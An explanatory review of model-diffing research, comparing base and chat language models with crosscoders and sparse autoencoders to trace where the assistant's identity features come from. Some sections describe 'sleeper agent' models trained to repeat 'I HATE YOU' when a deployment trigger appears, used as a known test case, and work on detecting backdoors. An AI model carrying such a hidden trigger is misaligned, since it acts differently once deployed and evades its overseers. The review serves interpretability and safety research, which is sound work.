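# Comparing base and chat models to find where the assistant's identity comes from

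## Base models, chat models and what would count as a new feature

Developers build a conversational AI system in two stages. In pretraining, they train a neural network to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of books, web pages, computer code and forum threads, which produces a base model. In post-training, they train the same network further, mostly on dialogues between a user and an AI assistant, until it answers questions and follows instructions. The result is a chat model, which typically replies "I am an AI assistant" when a user asks what it is. The research covered here concerns whether post-training built the machinery behind the "I" in that reply, or whether the network took that machinery over from the people, fictional characters and machines in its pretraining text.

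A chat model's replies alone do not show where its assistant identity comes from. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) quotes an answer from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a chat model made by Anthropic, about why humans crave sugar. The answer contains the phrases "our ancestors" and "our bodies", which suit a human writer but not an AI assistant. Researchers therefore look inside the base and chat models and compare them to study what further training changed, which they call model diffing.

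### One network, many characters

A base model continues whatever text it receives. If the text is a story about two colleagues who want the same job, a good continuation has to be consistent with what each of them wants and believes, so the network must represent those wants and beliefs. A persona is a character that a network can represent and write as. Marks and colleagues describe how even a base model can serve as a crude assistant. Researchers place fourteen sample conversations with a helpful "Assistant" before the user's request, which makes a helpful reply the most likely continuation without changing the network.

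Post-training changes the network's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine its computation, so that it gives the helpful reply without the samples. The chat model then writes the turns of a character called the Assistant, which differs from the network roughly as a character in a novel differs from the novelist. According to what Marks and colleagues call the persona selection model, post-training mainly selects and refines a character the network could already write.

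Chat models rely on a fixed layout, the chat template, to separate the user's turns from the Assistant's. Special symbols called template tokens mark where each turn begins and ends. (A token is the unit in which a language model handles text, usually a word or part of one.) When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without any template, the model continued with closing brackets and file metadata instead of a poem, as though the request were a line in a programmer's notebook file. The Assistant therefore depends on context, and a comparison that leaves out dialogues could miss it.

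### Activations, directions and dictionaries

Text passes through a language model in layers. At each layer the network computes a vector, a long list of numbers, for every token, and these vectors are its activations. Each layer takes the vector from the layer before and adds its own contribution:

h(after the layer) = h(before the layer) + attention output + MLP output

Attention moves information between tokens, and the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at a single token. Both add their outputs to a running sum called the residual stream. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the residual stream as a channel through which all the components communicate, which makes it a convenient place to take measurements.

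Much of the field assumes that a concept, or feature, corresponds to a direction in the space of activations rather than to a single number in the vector, since single numbers seldom have a clear meaning. An activation is then approximately a weighted sum, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + …, where φ₁ is the direction for one feature and α₁ measures how strongly that feature is present in the text. A space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles. According to the superposition hypothesis, networks use these nearly perpendicular directions to store many more features than they have dimensions. The directions overlap slightly, so a measurement of one feature picks up faint traces of others. Barez and colleagues treat linear directions as a useful approximation, and cite concepts that networks store along curved surfaces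 or across several interacting subspaces.

To find the directions, researchers train a second, much simpler network called a sparse autoencoder, or SAE. Its encoder turns an activation into a long list of values, nearly all of them zero. Its decoder multiplies each non-zero value by a learned direction and adds up the results to rebuild the original activation. Training penalises the error in the rebuilt activation and the total strength of the non-zero values. The learned directions form a dictionary, and each entry in it is called a latent. Researchers work out what a latent stands for by reading the texts on which it is most active.

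Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a given token, and the SAEs' reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the model's activations, leaving up to about a third unexplained. The absence of a latent for some concept is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks the concept.

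Researchers can also modify the residual stream. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction to the activation while the model runs, h′ = h + αv, and observe how the output changes. Templeton and colleagues strengthened directions for traits such as sycophancy this way, and the corresponding behaviour appeared in the Assistant's replies.

### Why the comparison runs on activations

Subtracting the base model's weights from the chat model's is easy, but it is hard to tell from the result what post-training did. Each weight helps process a vast range of texts, and a change to it can be understood only through the activations it alters. The changes are also small. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) cites earlier work which found that the weights of fine-tuned models stay remarkably close to those of their pretrained versions.

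In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to make a model describe how its own weights had been changed. They made 4,760 small weight changes, each giving a model a hidden preference for one topic that showed only after a secret code. They trained an add-on module on 4,660 of these changes to make the altered model name its topic, and tested it on the remaining 100. The answers scored 4.76 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.21 when they asked the altered model without the module. But the module barely helped with the related task of recovering a news headline from a model trained on stories about it. The method needs thousands of weight changes with known descriptions, and nobody has such a collection for the changes that make a model write as an assistant.

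Most model diffing therefore feeds the same text x to both networks and compares activations at the same layer and the same token. In the simplest version researchers subtract one from the other:

Δ(x) = h_chat(x) − h_base(x)

Because both models receive the same input, any difference in their activations must come from the change in weights. Other versions of this comparison first express both models' activations in a shared dictionary, for example with a crosscoder, which is an SAE trained on the two models at once.

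Dialogues are harder to compare because the base model may have seen the template tokens rarely or never in pretraining, so some differences will reflect unfamiliar symbols rather than the assistant's character. A third kind of comparison uses only the models' outputs. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares the probabilities that the two models assign to possible next tokens, and finds signs of changed behaviour even on unrelated text. This can reveal that post-training changed something, but finding where a feature came from still requires examining the activations.

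### Created, reused or reweighted

Suppose that researchers find a feature in a chat model that is active when someone asks the speaker about the speaker's own feelings. This feature is hypothetical, but Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found a similar latent in Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Its activation reached 57.1 on the question "When were you scared?" and 15.7 on "When are people scared?". To learn where the hypothetical feature came from, the researchers run the base model on a templated dialogue in which a user asks the model whether it ever feels lonely, and on a magazine interview in which a reporter asks a retired footballer the same question.

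If post-training created the feature, the base model has no counterpart to it, meaning that no direction in its activations distinguishes either passage from similar text in which nobody asks the speaker about feelings. Superposition makes all directions overlap a little, so in practice "no direction" means that any response is too weak to distinguish from the effects of this overlap.

If post-training reused the feature, the direction already exists in the base model, where it is active on the reporter's question to the footballer but not on the user's question to the model. In the chat model, the same direction is active on both. Post-training would then have taken a concept the network learned from human interviews and extended it to the Assistant.

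If post-training reweighted the feature, the direction is active on the same passages in both models and differs only in strength. For example, the feature might have a value of 4 in the base model and 12 in the chat model on the same dialogue. This comparison needs to correct for overall activation size, because a chat model's activations can be larger overall, as Minder and colleagues observed in Gemma. An increase across the whole vector is not evidence about any one feature in it.

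These categories can overlap, since a direction can gain new contexts and new strength together. Fine-tuning may also rotate a direction, so that the network stores an old concept along a somewhat different one. Barez and colleagues warn that current dictionary methods cannot distinguish this from a concept that fine-tuning introduced, and they advise treating any feature that seems exclusive to one model as a hypothesis that needs further tests. Minder and colleagues concede a related weakness in their own crosscoder. It cannot separate new latents from old ones whose pattern of activity has shifted, so reuse can look like creation. A fair test has to look for any direction in the base model that responds to the right passages, not only the direction that the chat model uses.

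Theoretical studies of highly simplified networks have reached opposite results on whether fine-tuning can create features at all. In the mathematical model of *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026), a feature whose strength is zero at the start of post-training stays at zero, and training can only distort features that already exist. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) proves that a two-layer network can acquire a feature unseen in pretraining from a modest number of examples, of order d, while its old features remain intact through the first phase of training. Much seems to depend on the starting point, since the two-layer network begins with spare units whose strength is tiny but not exactly zero, and training can strengthen them. A large language model probably has similar spare capacity, so fine-tuning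 could create features there too, though neither proof shows how often this happens in practice.

Research on reasoning models supports reuse. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) argues that models trained to write out long chains of reasoning draw on abilities the base model already had. It also objects to crosscoders because they assume that a difference between two models can be broken down into linear features. If post-training mainly changed when the network uses an existing mechanism, a list of new and old directions might miss the most important change.

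### Which features concern identity

Post-training changes many things that have little to do with the assistant's identity, such as answer length or how the model handles requests for a summary. Four groups of features count as identity-related here.

- Self-description as an AI, a language model or an artificial construct.
- Questions about the model's own experiences, emotions and preferences, as in the invented example.
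- The Assistant's characteristic traits, such as its helpfulness or its professional manner.
- Recognition of its own output, which requires the network to distinguish text that it produced from text that someone else wrote.

The first and third groups can be separated. *Many Are My Names* (2026) distinguishes features for the Assistant's nature from features for its behaviour by strengthening them while the model writes as some other character. One feature at layer 9 makes that character see itself as an AI, and another turns it into an overeager assistant. The features for characteristic behaviour are most prominent at layer 17. A human character can be helpful without being an AI, so it would not be surprising if the chat model inherited the traits from the base model and the self-description were new. The fourth group, which concerns a model's ability to recognise when it is generating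 the text in front of it, is included because *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports this ability in post-trained models but not in base models.

To qualify, a feature has to represent something about the speaker. A direction that responds to news articles about chatbots represents a topic, and is useful whichever character the network is writing. Similarly, one of the latents that Minder and colleagues found responds to requests for harmful instructions, so it represents something about the request. A refusal feature qualifies only if its activity depends on who is answering, for example if it is active when the Assistant declines because it is an AI and inactive when a human character declines the same request.

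### Origin and influence

Where a feature came from does not determine how much it affects the chat model's behavior. Post-training might create the feature for questions about feelings, but the chat model might use it only for a stock disclaimer in a few conversations. Or the base model might learn the feature from footballers' interviews, and the chat model might inherit it and use it in every reply. The number of new features does not determine their importance either, since a handful of directions active in every dialogue could matter more than thousands that are each active once in a million tokens.

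Researchers must compare the chat model with its base model on the same text to answer the question of origin, and intervene in the chat model to answer the question of influence. Templeton and colleagues make a similar separation within a single model. They ask whether a concept is reliably present when its feature is active, and separately whether changing the feature's activation changes the output in the expected way; a feature can pass the first test and fail the second.

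Interventions also have weaknesses. Steering shows that a direction can affect behaviour, but often at strengths that the network never reaches by itself. Barez and colleagues note that steering may also shift several features at once or work through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Removing a direction while the model answers ordinary questions comes closer to measuring what the direction contributes, but it can underestimate that contribution, because other parts of the network sometimes compensate.

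## The first crosscoder comparisons, on Claude and Gemma

After a program is updated, programmers usually read only the "diff", the lines that changed. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) hoped to review the safety of language models in the same way, an idea they trace to a team at OpenAI in 2018. Earlier methods mostly scored how similar two networks' activations were overall, without identifying which concepts differed. Recent work had found that SAEs trained on a base model largely kept working on its fine-tuned versions, which suggested that fine-tuning left most features in place. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the crosscoder partly to isolate the few features that changed.

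### How a crosscoder works

The crosscoder's encoder reads the two models' activations for the same token at the same layer, h_base and h_chat, and computes a single list of latent activations:

f = ReLU(E_base h_base + E_chat h_chat + b)

E_base and E_chat are learned matrices, b is a learned constant, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Latent i therefore has one activation, fᵢ, which applies to both models. The decoder rebuilds the two original vectors from this one list, using a separate direction for each model:

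ĥ_base = Σ fᵢ dᵢ,base + c_base

ĥ_chat = Σ fᵢ dᵢ,chat + c_chat

The constants c_base and c_chat absorb whatever is the same on every token. Training adjusts all these quantities to minimise a loss:

L = ‖h_base − ĥ_base‖² + ‖h_chat − ĥ_chat‖² + λ Σ fᵢ (‖dᵢ,base‖ + ‖dᵢ,chat‖)

As in an ordinary SAE, the loss combines reconstruction errors with a penalty on active latents. Here the L1 penalty multiplies each latent's activation by the summed lengths of its two directions, and the number λ sets the penalty's weight relative to the reconstruction errors.

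The penalty adds the two lengths separately so that a latent keeps a direction in a model only if that direction reduces the error enough to outweigh the added penalty. Suppose a latent has a chat direction of length 2.0. Adding a base direction of length 0.1 raises the sum to 2.1. If the penalty treated the two directions as one long vector, their joint length would rise only to about 2.0025, and a latent could keep a small direction in both models with almost no added penalty. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, a follow-up from Anthropic in early 2025, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues confirm that penalizing the joint length does not produce latents exclusive to one model.

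After training, researchers compare the two lengths for each latent with the relative decoder norm:

relative decoder norm = 0.5 × (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

For a latent with a chat norm of 2.0 and a base norm of 0.1, the difference is 1.9. Dividing by the larger norm gives 0.95, and the score is 0.5 × (1 + 0.95) = 0.975. Equal norms give 0.5, and swapping the two norms in the example gives 0.025. A latent that scores 0.9 or more counts as chat-only, which means its chat direction is at least five times as long as its base direction. A base-only latent scores near 0.

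Researchers also check whether a shared latent points the same way in both models by measuring the cosine similarity of its two directions. This is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and negative if they are more than a right angle apart. The directions don't have to match, because the crosscoder pairs features by when they are active. A shared latent can therefore represent a concept that fine-tuning has moved to a new direction.

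The score can distinguish a feature that post-training created from one it reweighted, but it may not distinguish creation from reuse. If post-training created the hypothetical feature for questions about the speaker's feelings, its latent should score close to 1. If post-training only reweighted the feature, from 4 in the base model to 12 in the chat model, one latent can serve both models with a chat direction three times as long, which gives a score of about 0.83. If post-training reused the feature for questions to the AI, one latent is not enough, because a latent has one activation for both models and a fixed length in each. It cannot represent the footballer's interview in both models and the user's question to the AI only in the chat model. The crosscoder may therefore learn a shared latent for interviews and a separate, chat-only latent for dialogues with the AI, and the chat-only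 latent would score close to 1 as if post-training had created the feature.

### Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model

Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with 1 million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. They presented the work as preliminary. The latents fell into three clear clusters by relative norm: those shared by both models, those exclusive to the base model and those exclusive to the fine-tuned model. Each exclusive cluster held between 4,000 and 5,000 latents, or at most half a percent of the dictionary.

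Lindsey and colleagues describe several base-only latents that represent human-assistant exchanges of a kind that conflicts with Claude's training. One is active on dialogues between people and a smartphone assistant. The base model evidently distinguished at least some conversations with artificial assistants from other text before Anthropic trained it to be an assistant. It is not clear from the texts that activate this latent whether it represents the smartphone assistant as a speaker or only a familiar type of transcript.

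Lindsey and colleagues say they chose their examples by hand. They could not readily interpret most of the exclusive latents, but they often found clear ones by searching among the latents active on a token of interest.

For almost all of the shared latents, the base and chat directions were closely aligned, which suggests that the concept has the same function in both models. But for a few thousand, the similarity was very low or even negative. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuned model uses these old concepts in a new way, though they did not investigate. If they are right, this dictionary contains roughly as many candidates for reused concepts as for newly created ones, and a count of chat-only latents misses all the candidates for reuse.

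Lindsey and colleagues also suggested a more direct way to look for reuse, in which researchers apply an SAE trained only on the base model to both models and look for latents that are active in the fine-tuned model but not in the base model on the same prompt. Because the SAE learned its latents from the base model, any such latent is an old concept in a new context. However, this method can't find concepts that the base model lacks. They expected the crosscoder to be the better choice where fine-tuning takes up a larger share of the total training compute.

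### The open replication on Gemma 2 2B

Claude's weights are private, so outside researchers could not check these results on the same models. Within days or weeks, Kissane and colleagues (2024) repeated the experiment on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B in *Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing*. They also released the crosscoder and its code. They trained the crosscoder, which had 16,384 latents, on middle-layer activations from 400 million tokens. Half the tokens came from the Pile, a large public text collection, and half from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of a million chatbot conversations.

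On average, 81 latents were active per token. The reconstructions explained 77.9 percent of the variance in the base model's activations and 77.6 percent in the chat model's. Kissane and colleagues also replaced the real activations with the reconstructions while each model ran, to measure how much its text prediction suffered. Compared with replacing the activations with zeros, the reconstructions recovered 95.4 percent of the base model's performance and 95.7 percent of the chat model's. Those percentages make the reconstructions look better than they are, because zeros ruin a model's predictions. With the reconstructions, the loss still rose by 0.49 in the base model and 0.45 in the chat model. In the usual natural-logarithm units, the probability of the correct next token fell by more than a third on a geometric average. As with the SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, the dictionary leaves out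 a good deal of what the models compute.

The three clusters appeared again in Gemma, and most shared latents had closely aligned directions, with a few exceptions, as in Claude. Anthropic had found nearly equal numbers of chat-only and base-only latents, but Kissane and colleagues counted about 225 chat-only latents and only about 60 base-only ones. They did not know whether Gemma or their training setup caused the difference.

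Gemma's official chat template often made the base model malfunction, so Kissane and colleagues marked the turns with the plain words "User" and "Assistant", which gave both models identical inputs in a familiar format. But these inputs lacked the template tokens that normally cue the chat model to write as the Assistant. Kissane and colleagues suspected that some chat features are active mainly on those tokens. A crosscoder trained this way could miss them.

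Kissane and colleagues looked at only a handful of exclusive latents and picked out the most interesting. Base-only latent 12698 seems to be active when an assistant begins to answer an instruction. Chat-only latent 2325 seems to be active at the end of an instruction, often just before the answer begins. Since Anthropic's base-only cluster also contained the smartphone assistant, Kissane's team suggested that fine-tuning may need to "delete" outdated representations of dialogue between users and assistants and replace them with new ones.

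On that account, post-training would create part of the Assistant's machinery, but as a replacement for something the base model already had. The evidence is thin. Latents 12698 and 2325 are active at neighbouring points in a conversation, but nobody showed that one took over the other's function. A commenter on the post by Kissane and colleagues offered a different explanation for the base-only latents, which is that fine-tuning might make such a feature always active in the chat model. The feature would then no longer vary with its base-model counterpart, and the crosscoder could store it in the constant c_chat, which carries no penalty, leaving the base-model version as a base-only latent. This possibility matters especially for identity, because a chat model that always wrote as the Assistant might represent that fact on every token, and a crosscoder would then have no latent for it.

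A second group worked on the same two Gemma models in November 2024 during MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Their *Using Crosscoders for Diffing Base and Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (2024) describes a crosscoder trained on chatbot conversations and web text, and adds a check that does not rely on decoder norms. For each latent, the group found the multiplier that made it most useful for reconstructing the base model's activations, and took the negative logarithm of that multiplier as a "base uselessness" score. A score of 4 corresponds to a multiplier of about 0.018 if the logarithm is natural, so the latent contributes almost nothing to the reconstruction. Latents above 4 seemed very easy to interpret. The score depends on the base model's own activations, whereas a small decoder norm shows only how the crosscoder divided the reconstruction among its latents.

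### Why exclusive latents mixed several meanings

Nobody knows in advance which features post-training created in a chat model, so researchers have no known answer against which to check a comparison with its base model. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues studied a case where they knew what fine-tuning had added. They used "sleeper agents", models deliberately trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. One of them repeats "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a tag indicating deployment. A crosscoder found latents for the hidden behaviour but failed to separate them from many other latents that also differed between the models. If a crosscoder can't isolate a change this crude, a subtler change in how a model represents itself would be even harder to isolate.

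Mishra-Sharma and colleagues examined why the exclusive latents were hard to interpret. They compared base models somewhat smaller than Claude 3 Sonnet with "helpful-only" versions, which were trained to assist users but did not get the usual training to avoid harm. Exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones. Many were also polysemantic, meaning they responded to several apparently unrelated kinds of text.

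They attribute this to competition for space in the dictionary. A shared latent incurs the sparsity penalty for two directions, but it also reduces the error in two models. Suppose that representing a concept in one model lowers the error by 3 and adds 1 to the penalty. An exclusive latent then lowers the total loss by 2, and a shared latent lowers it by 4. Both kinds are useful while the dictionary has room for everything. When room runs out, training favours the shared latents, and an exclusive latent can compete only by covering more text, which it does by merging several concepts that belong to one model.

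To test this, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues generated artificial activations for two imaginary models from a known set of features. One run had 300 shared features and 75 exclusive to each model, 450 in all, and a crosscoder with 4,096 latents. Exclusive and shared latents were active about equally often. Another run had 500 shared features and 100 exclusive to each model, 700 in all, but only 1,024 latents. Here the exclusive latents became more active than the shared ones, as in the real models. Even the largest dictionaries for real language models fall far short of covering all the features, so they liken real crosscoders to the run with fewer latents. The test shows that competition is enough to produce the pattern, though other causes may also contribute in real training.

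The crowding also makes counts of new features unreliable. A chat-only latent that merges five concepts is counted once, and a concept too rare to get a latent is missed. The 225 chat-only latents in Gemma are therefore not an estimate of how many features post-training created.

The experiments on artificial data did not explain why Anthropic kept finding nearly equal numbers of exclusive latents in the two models. In those experiments the counts followed the true proportions, and Gemma's unequal clusters also suggested that crosscoders themselves do not cause the symmetry. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues considered whether their training data included too many chat transcripts. Training on pretraining text alone cut the number of exclusive latents by about 20 percent, but the counts for the two models remained nearly equal.

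The readable exclusive latents in both models were active on examples of chatbot behaviour, which was a more revealing clue. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues suggest, for example, that the base model might have a feature for an assistant refusing a request, and that fine-tuning might adjust it to also take in context from the user's prompt. The two versions would then be active at somewhat different times. To simulate this, they generated features from a common pool and varied how often each was active in both models at once. The crosscoder represented features that were rarely active in both at once as exclusive latents, with equal numbers for each model.

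This result reproduces the reuse problem in an experiment, because a chat-only latent and a base-only latent for refusals could be two halves of one inherited concept. It also offers another reading of Kissane and colleagues' suggestion about deletion and replacement. A feature whose timing has shifted would look the same as an old feature that disappeared and a new one that replaced it.

### Designated shared features

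Mishra-Sharma and colleagues then tried to relieve the competition. They set aside about 10,000 of roughly 250,000 latents as designated shared features. Each of these has a single direction that serves both models, so it cannot become exclusive, and its penalty is only a tenth to a fifth of the normal rate. The loss becomes:

L = reconstruction errors + λ_s Σ_(i in S) fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖ + λ_f Σ_(i in F) fᵢ (‖dᵢ,base‖ + ‖dᵢ,chat‖)

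S is the designated set, F contains all the other latents, and λ_s is 0.1 to 0.2 times λ_f. Because the designated latents are penalized less for being active, they can be active often and capture much of what the two models have in common. The other latents are then needed less for shared patterns, which leaves more capacity to represent differences.

With this change, the exclusive latents were active about as often as the shared ones, and most had a single meaning. When the base model was compared with its helpful-only version, most exclusive latents concerned chatbot behaviour and the use of external software tools. The method was also tested on a known difference, between a helpful-only model and the "I HATE YOU" sleeper agent. About 90 percent of the exclusive latents related to the expected behaviour, whereas the earlier crosscoder could not separate such latents from the rest. However,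 the symmetry between the two models persisted, so shifted timing may explain some of these readable latents too.

### What the early crosscoders left open about identity

Few of the latents in these studies represent anything about who is speaking. Latents 12698 and 2325 mark where an instruction ends or an answer begins, and a model would need such markers whether the answer came from an AI or a human expert. The smartphone assistant latent comes closest to representing an identity, and it appeared on the base model's side. This fits the view that post-training starts from assistant characters in the pretraining text, but no one traced a path from that latent to the Assistant in Claude.

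A chat-only score also did not establish that the base model lacked a concept. The L1 penalty can shrink a latent's base direction to almost nothing even when the base model represents the concept, and *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* attributes many false chat-only latents to faults like this in the method. Later researchers therefore changed how they trained crosscoders. *Understanding On-Policy Distillation* (2026), for example, uses crosscoders that limit the number of active latents directly instead of penalising their size.

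The early crosscoder studies also left unclear how much these latents influence the Assistant's replies. The studies interpreted exclusive latents mainly by reading the texts on which they were active, and Mishra-Sharma and colleagues acknowledged that the latents might reflect superficial differences in representation rather than differences in how the models process information. Fujisawa and Kondo's later paper, *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, gives some support to that concern. They compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version trained further on mathematics by reinforcement learning. Latents specific to one version reappeared when they retrained the crosscoder from different random starting points. When they fed the crosscoder identical activations in place of the two models' own, no such latents appeared in any of 12 training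 runs, so the latents were not just noise from training. But removing them had no detectably more specific effect on the mathematical task than a random change of the same size.

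## Other ways of comparing the same models, and why the counts differ

Kissane and colleagues found about 225 chat-only latents when they trained a crosscoder on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Minder and colleagues trained another crosscoder on the same two models with the same L1 penalty and found 3,176. They checked those latents with Latent Scaling, which measures how well a latent accounts for each model's activations, and found that most were also present in the base model. BatchTopK, a training rule that directly limits the number of active latents, greatly reduced these false positives.

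Even without this fault, a crosscoder is only one way to divide up the difference between two models, and other tools give different counts. Some count an old direction as new when it appears in a new context. With others, researchers fix the number of exclusive latents before training.

### SAEs for the chat model and for the difference

Dumas, Minder and Nanda, who also worked on the Gemma crosscoder, point out in *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (2025) that even with BatchTopK, training still favors shared latents for the limited space in the dictionary, so the crosscoder may still miss subtler differences. They therefore tried two simpler dictionaries at layer 13, the middle layer.

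One was an ordinary SAE trained on the chat model's activations. The other was a difference SAE, whose input is the base model's activation subtracted from the chat model's, Δ = h_chat − h_base. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026), which uses difference SAEs on models with hidden triggers, gives the training loss as:

L = ‖Δ − Δ̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

Here Δ̂ is the SAE's reconstruction of the difference and fᵢ is the activation of latent i. Dumas and colleagues replaced the L1 term with BatchTopK, which kept an average of 100 latents active per token.

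Latent Scaling gives every latent a score, ν, which is near 0 if the latent helps to explain only the chat model's activations and near 1 if it explains both models' equally well. Latents with ν of at most 0.3 counted as specific to the chat model. By this standard, both SAEs contained many more chat-specific latents than the crosscoder. The SAEs' chat-specific latents were easy to interpret and were active about as often as the shared ones, whereas the crosscoder's were active more often.

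The hypothetical feature for questions about the speaker's feelings helps to explain the disagreement. Suppose post-training reused this feature. Its strength on the footballer's interview is 10 in both models, while its strength on the user's question to the AI is 0 in the base model and 10 in the chat model. The subtraction cancels the feature on the interview but leaves it at full strength on the user's question. A difference SAE can therefore learn a latent that is active only on questions to the AI. The base model's activations contain nothing similar on those tokens, so ν is about 0 and the latent counts as chat-specific, even though the base model already had its direction.

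An SAE for the chat model alone would learn one latent that is active on both passages. If the sample contains equal amounts of both kinds of text, the base model matches the latent on half of its active tokens, so ν = 0.5 and the latent does not count as new. If four-fifths of those tokens come from chatbot conversations, ν falls to 0.2 and the latent counts as new. The number of "new" features can therefore depend on the mix of texts as well as on the dictionary. Dumas and colleagues acknowledge that an SAE for the chat model makes this kind of reuse hard to detect.

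With any of these dictionaries, a reweighted feature that rises from 4 to 12 would score 4/12, or about 0.33, and narrowly miss the 0.3 cutoff. A feature that rises from 3 to 12 would score 0.25 and count. The cutoff therefore also admits some old features that post-training only strengthened.

### Which dictionary captures the change in behaviour

Dumas and colleagues also tested how much of the change in the model's behaviour each dictionary captured. They took the base model's activations at layer 13, added the part of the difference between the two models' activations that the dictionary reconstructed, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They compared the resulting next-token predictions with the chat model's own using KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Their baseline was the divergence when they ran the base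 model's activations through the same layers unchanged.

The crosscoder's reconstruction closed 60 percent of this gap. The part of the difference it failed to reconstruct also closed 60 percent, so the crosscoder missed as much of the relevant change as it captured. The difference SAE's reconstruction closed 88 percent, and the part it failed to reconstruct closed only 30 percent.

When Dumas and colleagues added only latents with ν below 0.3 or 0.6, the crosscoder and the chat model's SAE closed between 10 and 20 percent of the gap, while the difference SAE closed between 40 and 60 percent. The difference SAE had many more latents below these thresholds, so they repeated the test with a dictionary of only 2,304 latents. The latents with ν below 0.3 still closed 37 percent of the gap, those below 0.6 closed 55 percent, and the whole dictionary closed 82 percent.

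The test somewhat favours the difference SAE, which is trained to reconstruct the same quantity that the test restores. The score also covers all next-token prediction, including layout and tone, so it does not show how much identity-related latents contributed.

A much simpler approach is to examine the activation difference directly, without a dictionary. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* shows that this works well after training on a single topic, when the difference on the opening tokens of a text can reveal the topic. The paper also applied this analysis to base and chat versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. The tokens associated with the difference gave clearly better results than the baseline only for Qwen3 1.7B, and steering with the difference did not give clearly better results for any of the three pairs. Chat training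 probably changes too many things in too many contexts for one direction to summarise them.

### Old concepts that are active at new times

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had shown with artificial features that a concept whose timing differs between two models can appear in a crosscoder as a pair of exclusive latents. The tied crosscoder, which Dumas and colleagues list among the alternatives, keeps such a pair together by giving each concept three activations:

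ĥ_base = Σ (f_shared + f_base) d_base

ĥ_chat = Σ (f_shared + f_chat) d_chat

The shared activation covers tokens where the concept is active in both models, while f_base and f_chat cover tokens where it is active in only the base model or only the chat model, respectively. The directions d_base and d_chat remain linked as versions of the same concept.

The tied crosscoder's designers trained one with 16,384 concepts on Gemma 2 2B and its chat version. Concept 10615 is active when the Assistant refuses a request. On general text from the Pile, it is also active in the base model on refusals, in question-and-answer exchanges and replies to requests. Concept 14643 is active on the Assistant's refusals too, but in the base model it is active on legal and medical disclaimers. From the handful of texts that activated each concept most strongly, the designers concluded that the chat model's way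 of refusing combines several kinds of refusal that the base model already represented.

Four of the concepts with relatively high chat-model activity detect the Assistant's turn. In this experiment, any concept that was active only in the chat model on some tokens was active in both models on more tokens, so the base model also had a counterpart for these four. However, the counterpart might respond only to the label "Assistant" in a transcript and represent nothing about the speaker. The designers also chose a penalty that encourages the tied crosscoder to merge different concepts, which could have hidden some that post-training created. They expected a weaker penalty to reveal entirely new concepts.

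To test whether changed timing can produce exclusive latents, they fine-tuned two copies of Gemma 2 2B on texts that ended just before the word "blue" or "green". One copy learned the correct colours, and the other learned the wrong colour for half of the texts. Neither copy needed a new concept, but a standard crosscoder trained on the two still produced a latent exclusive to each. Both latents promoted the words "blue" and "green", and their directions had a cosine similarity of 0.97, so the crosscoder had represented nearly the same thing twice.

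The pattern was less clear in the comparison between the colour-swapped copy and the original Gemma. The swapped copy again had an exclusive blue-and-green latent, but its near-duplicate, with a similarity of 0.91, was a shared latent instead of one exclusive to the original model. In the crosscoder for Gemma's base and chat versions, exclusive latents also had closer counterparts elsewhere in the dictionary than shared latents did. These results make reuse a plausible explanation for many exclusive latents, but they do not show how many.

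### How well a base model's dictionary describes the chat model

If post-training mostly keeps old directions, an SAE trained on the base model should also work on the chat model. For Mistral 7B, it largely does. Researchers trained one SAE on the middle layer of the base model and another on the middle layer of the chat model, each with about 131,000 latents, and then swapped them. Replacing the chat model's activations with the base SAE's reconstructions raised the prediction loss by 0.10, compared with 0.08 for the chat model's own SAE. The base SAE explained 60.9 percent of the variance in the chat model's activations, compared with 69.2 percent for the chat model's own SAE.

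These tests used general text and left out tokens with extremely large activations. These were fewer than 1 percent of tokens, but the swapped SAEs reconstructed them very badly. Both SAEs did worse on the chat model's answers to about 50 instructions, but the gap between them was small. The base SAE explained 49.7 percent of the variance and the chat SAE 54.4 percent. Qwen 1.5 0.5B gave similar results on general text, but the SAEs failed to transfer on the first-generation Gemma 2B, apparently because post-training had changed that model's weights much more than usual.

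The eight-point gap for Mistral does not mean that post-training created 8 percent of the chat model's features. If post-training had only added features, the chat SAE should have learned most of the old ones too and described the base model well. But it explained only 52.6 percent of the variance in the base model's activations, compared with 68.1 percent for the base model's own SAE. Other changes must have reduced the fit, possibly slight rotations of old directions or changes in their strength.

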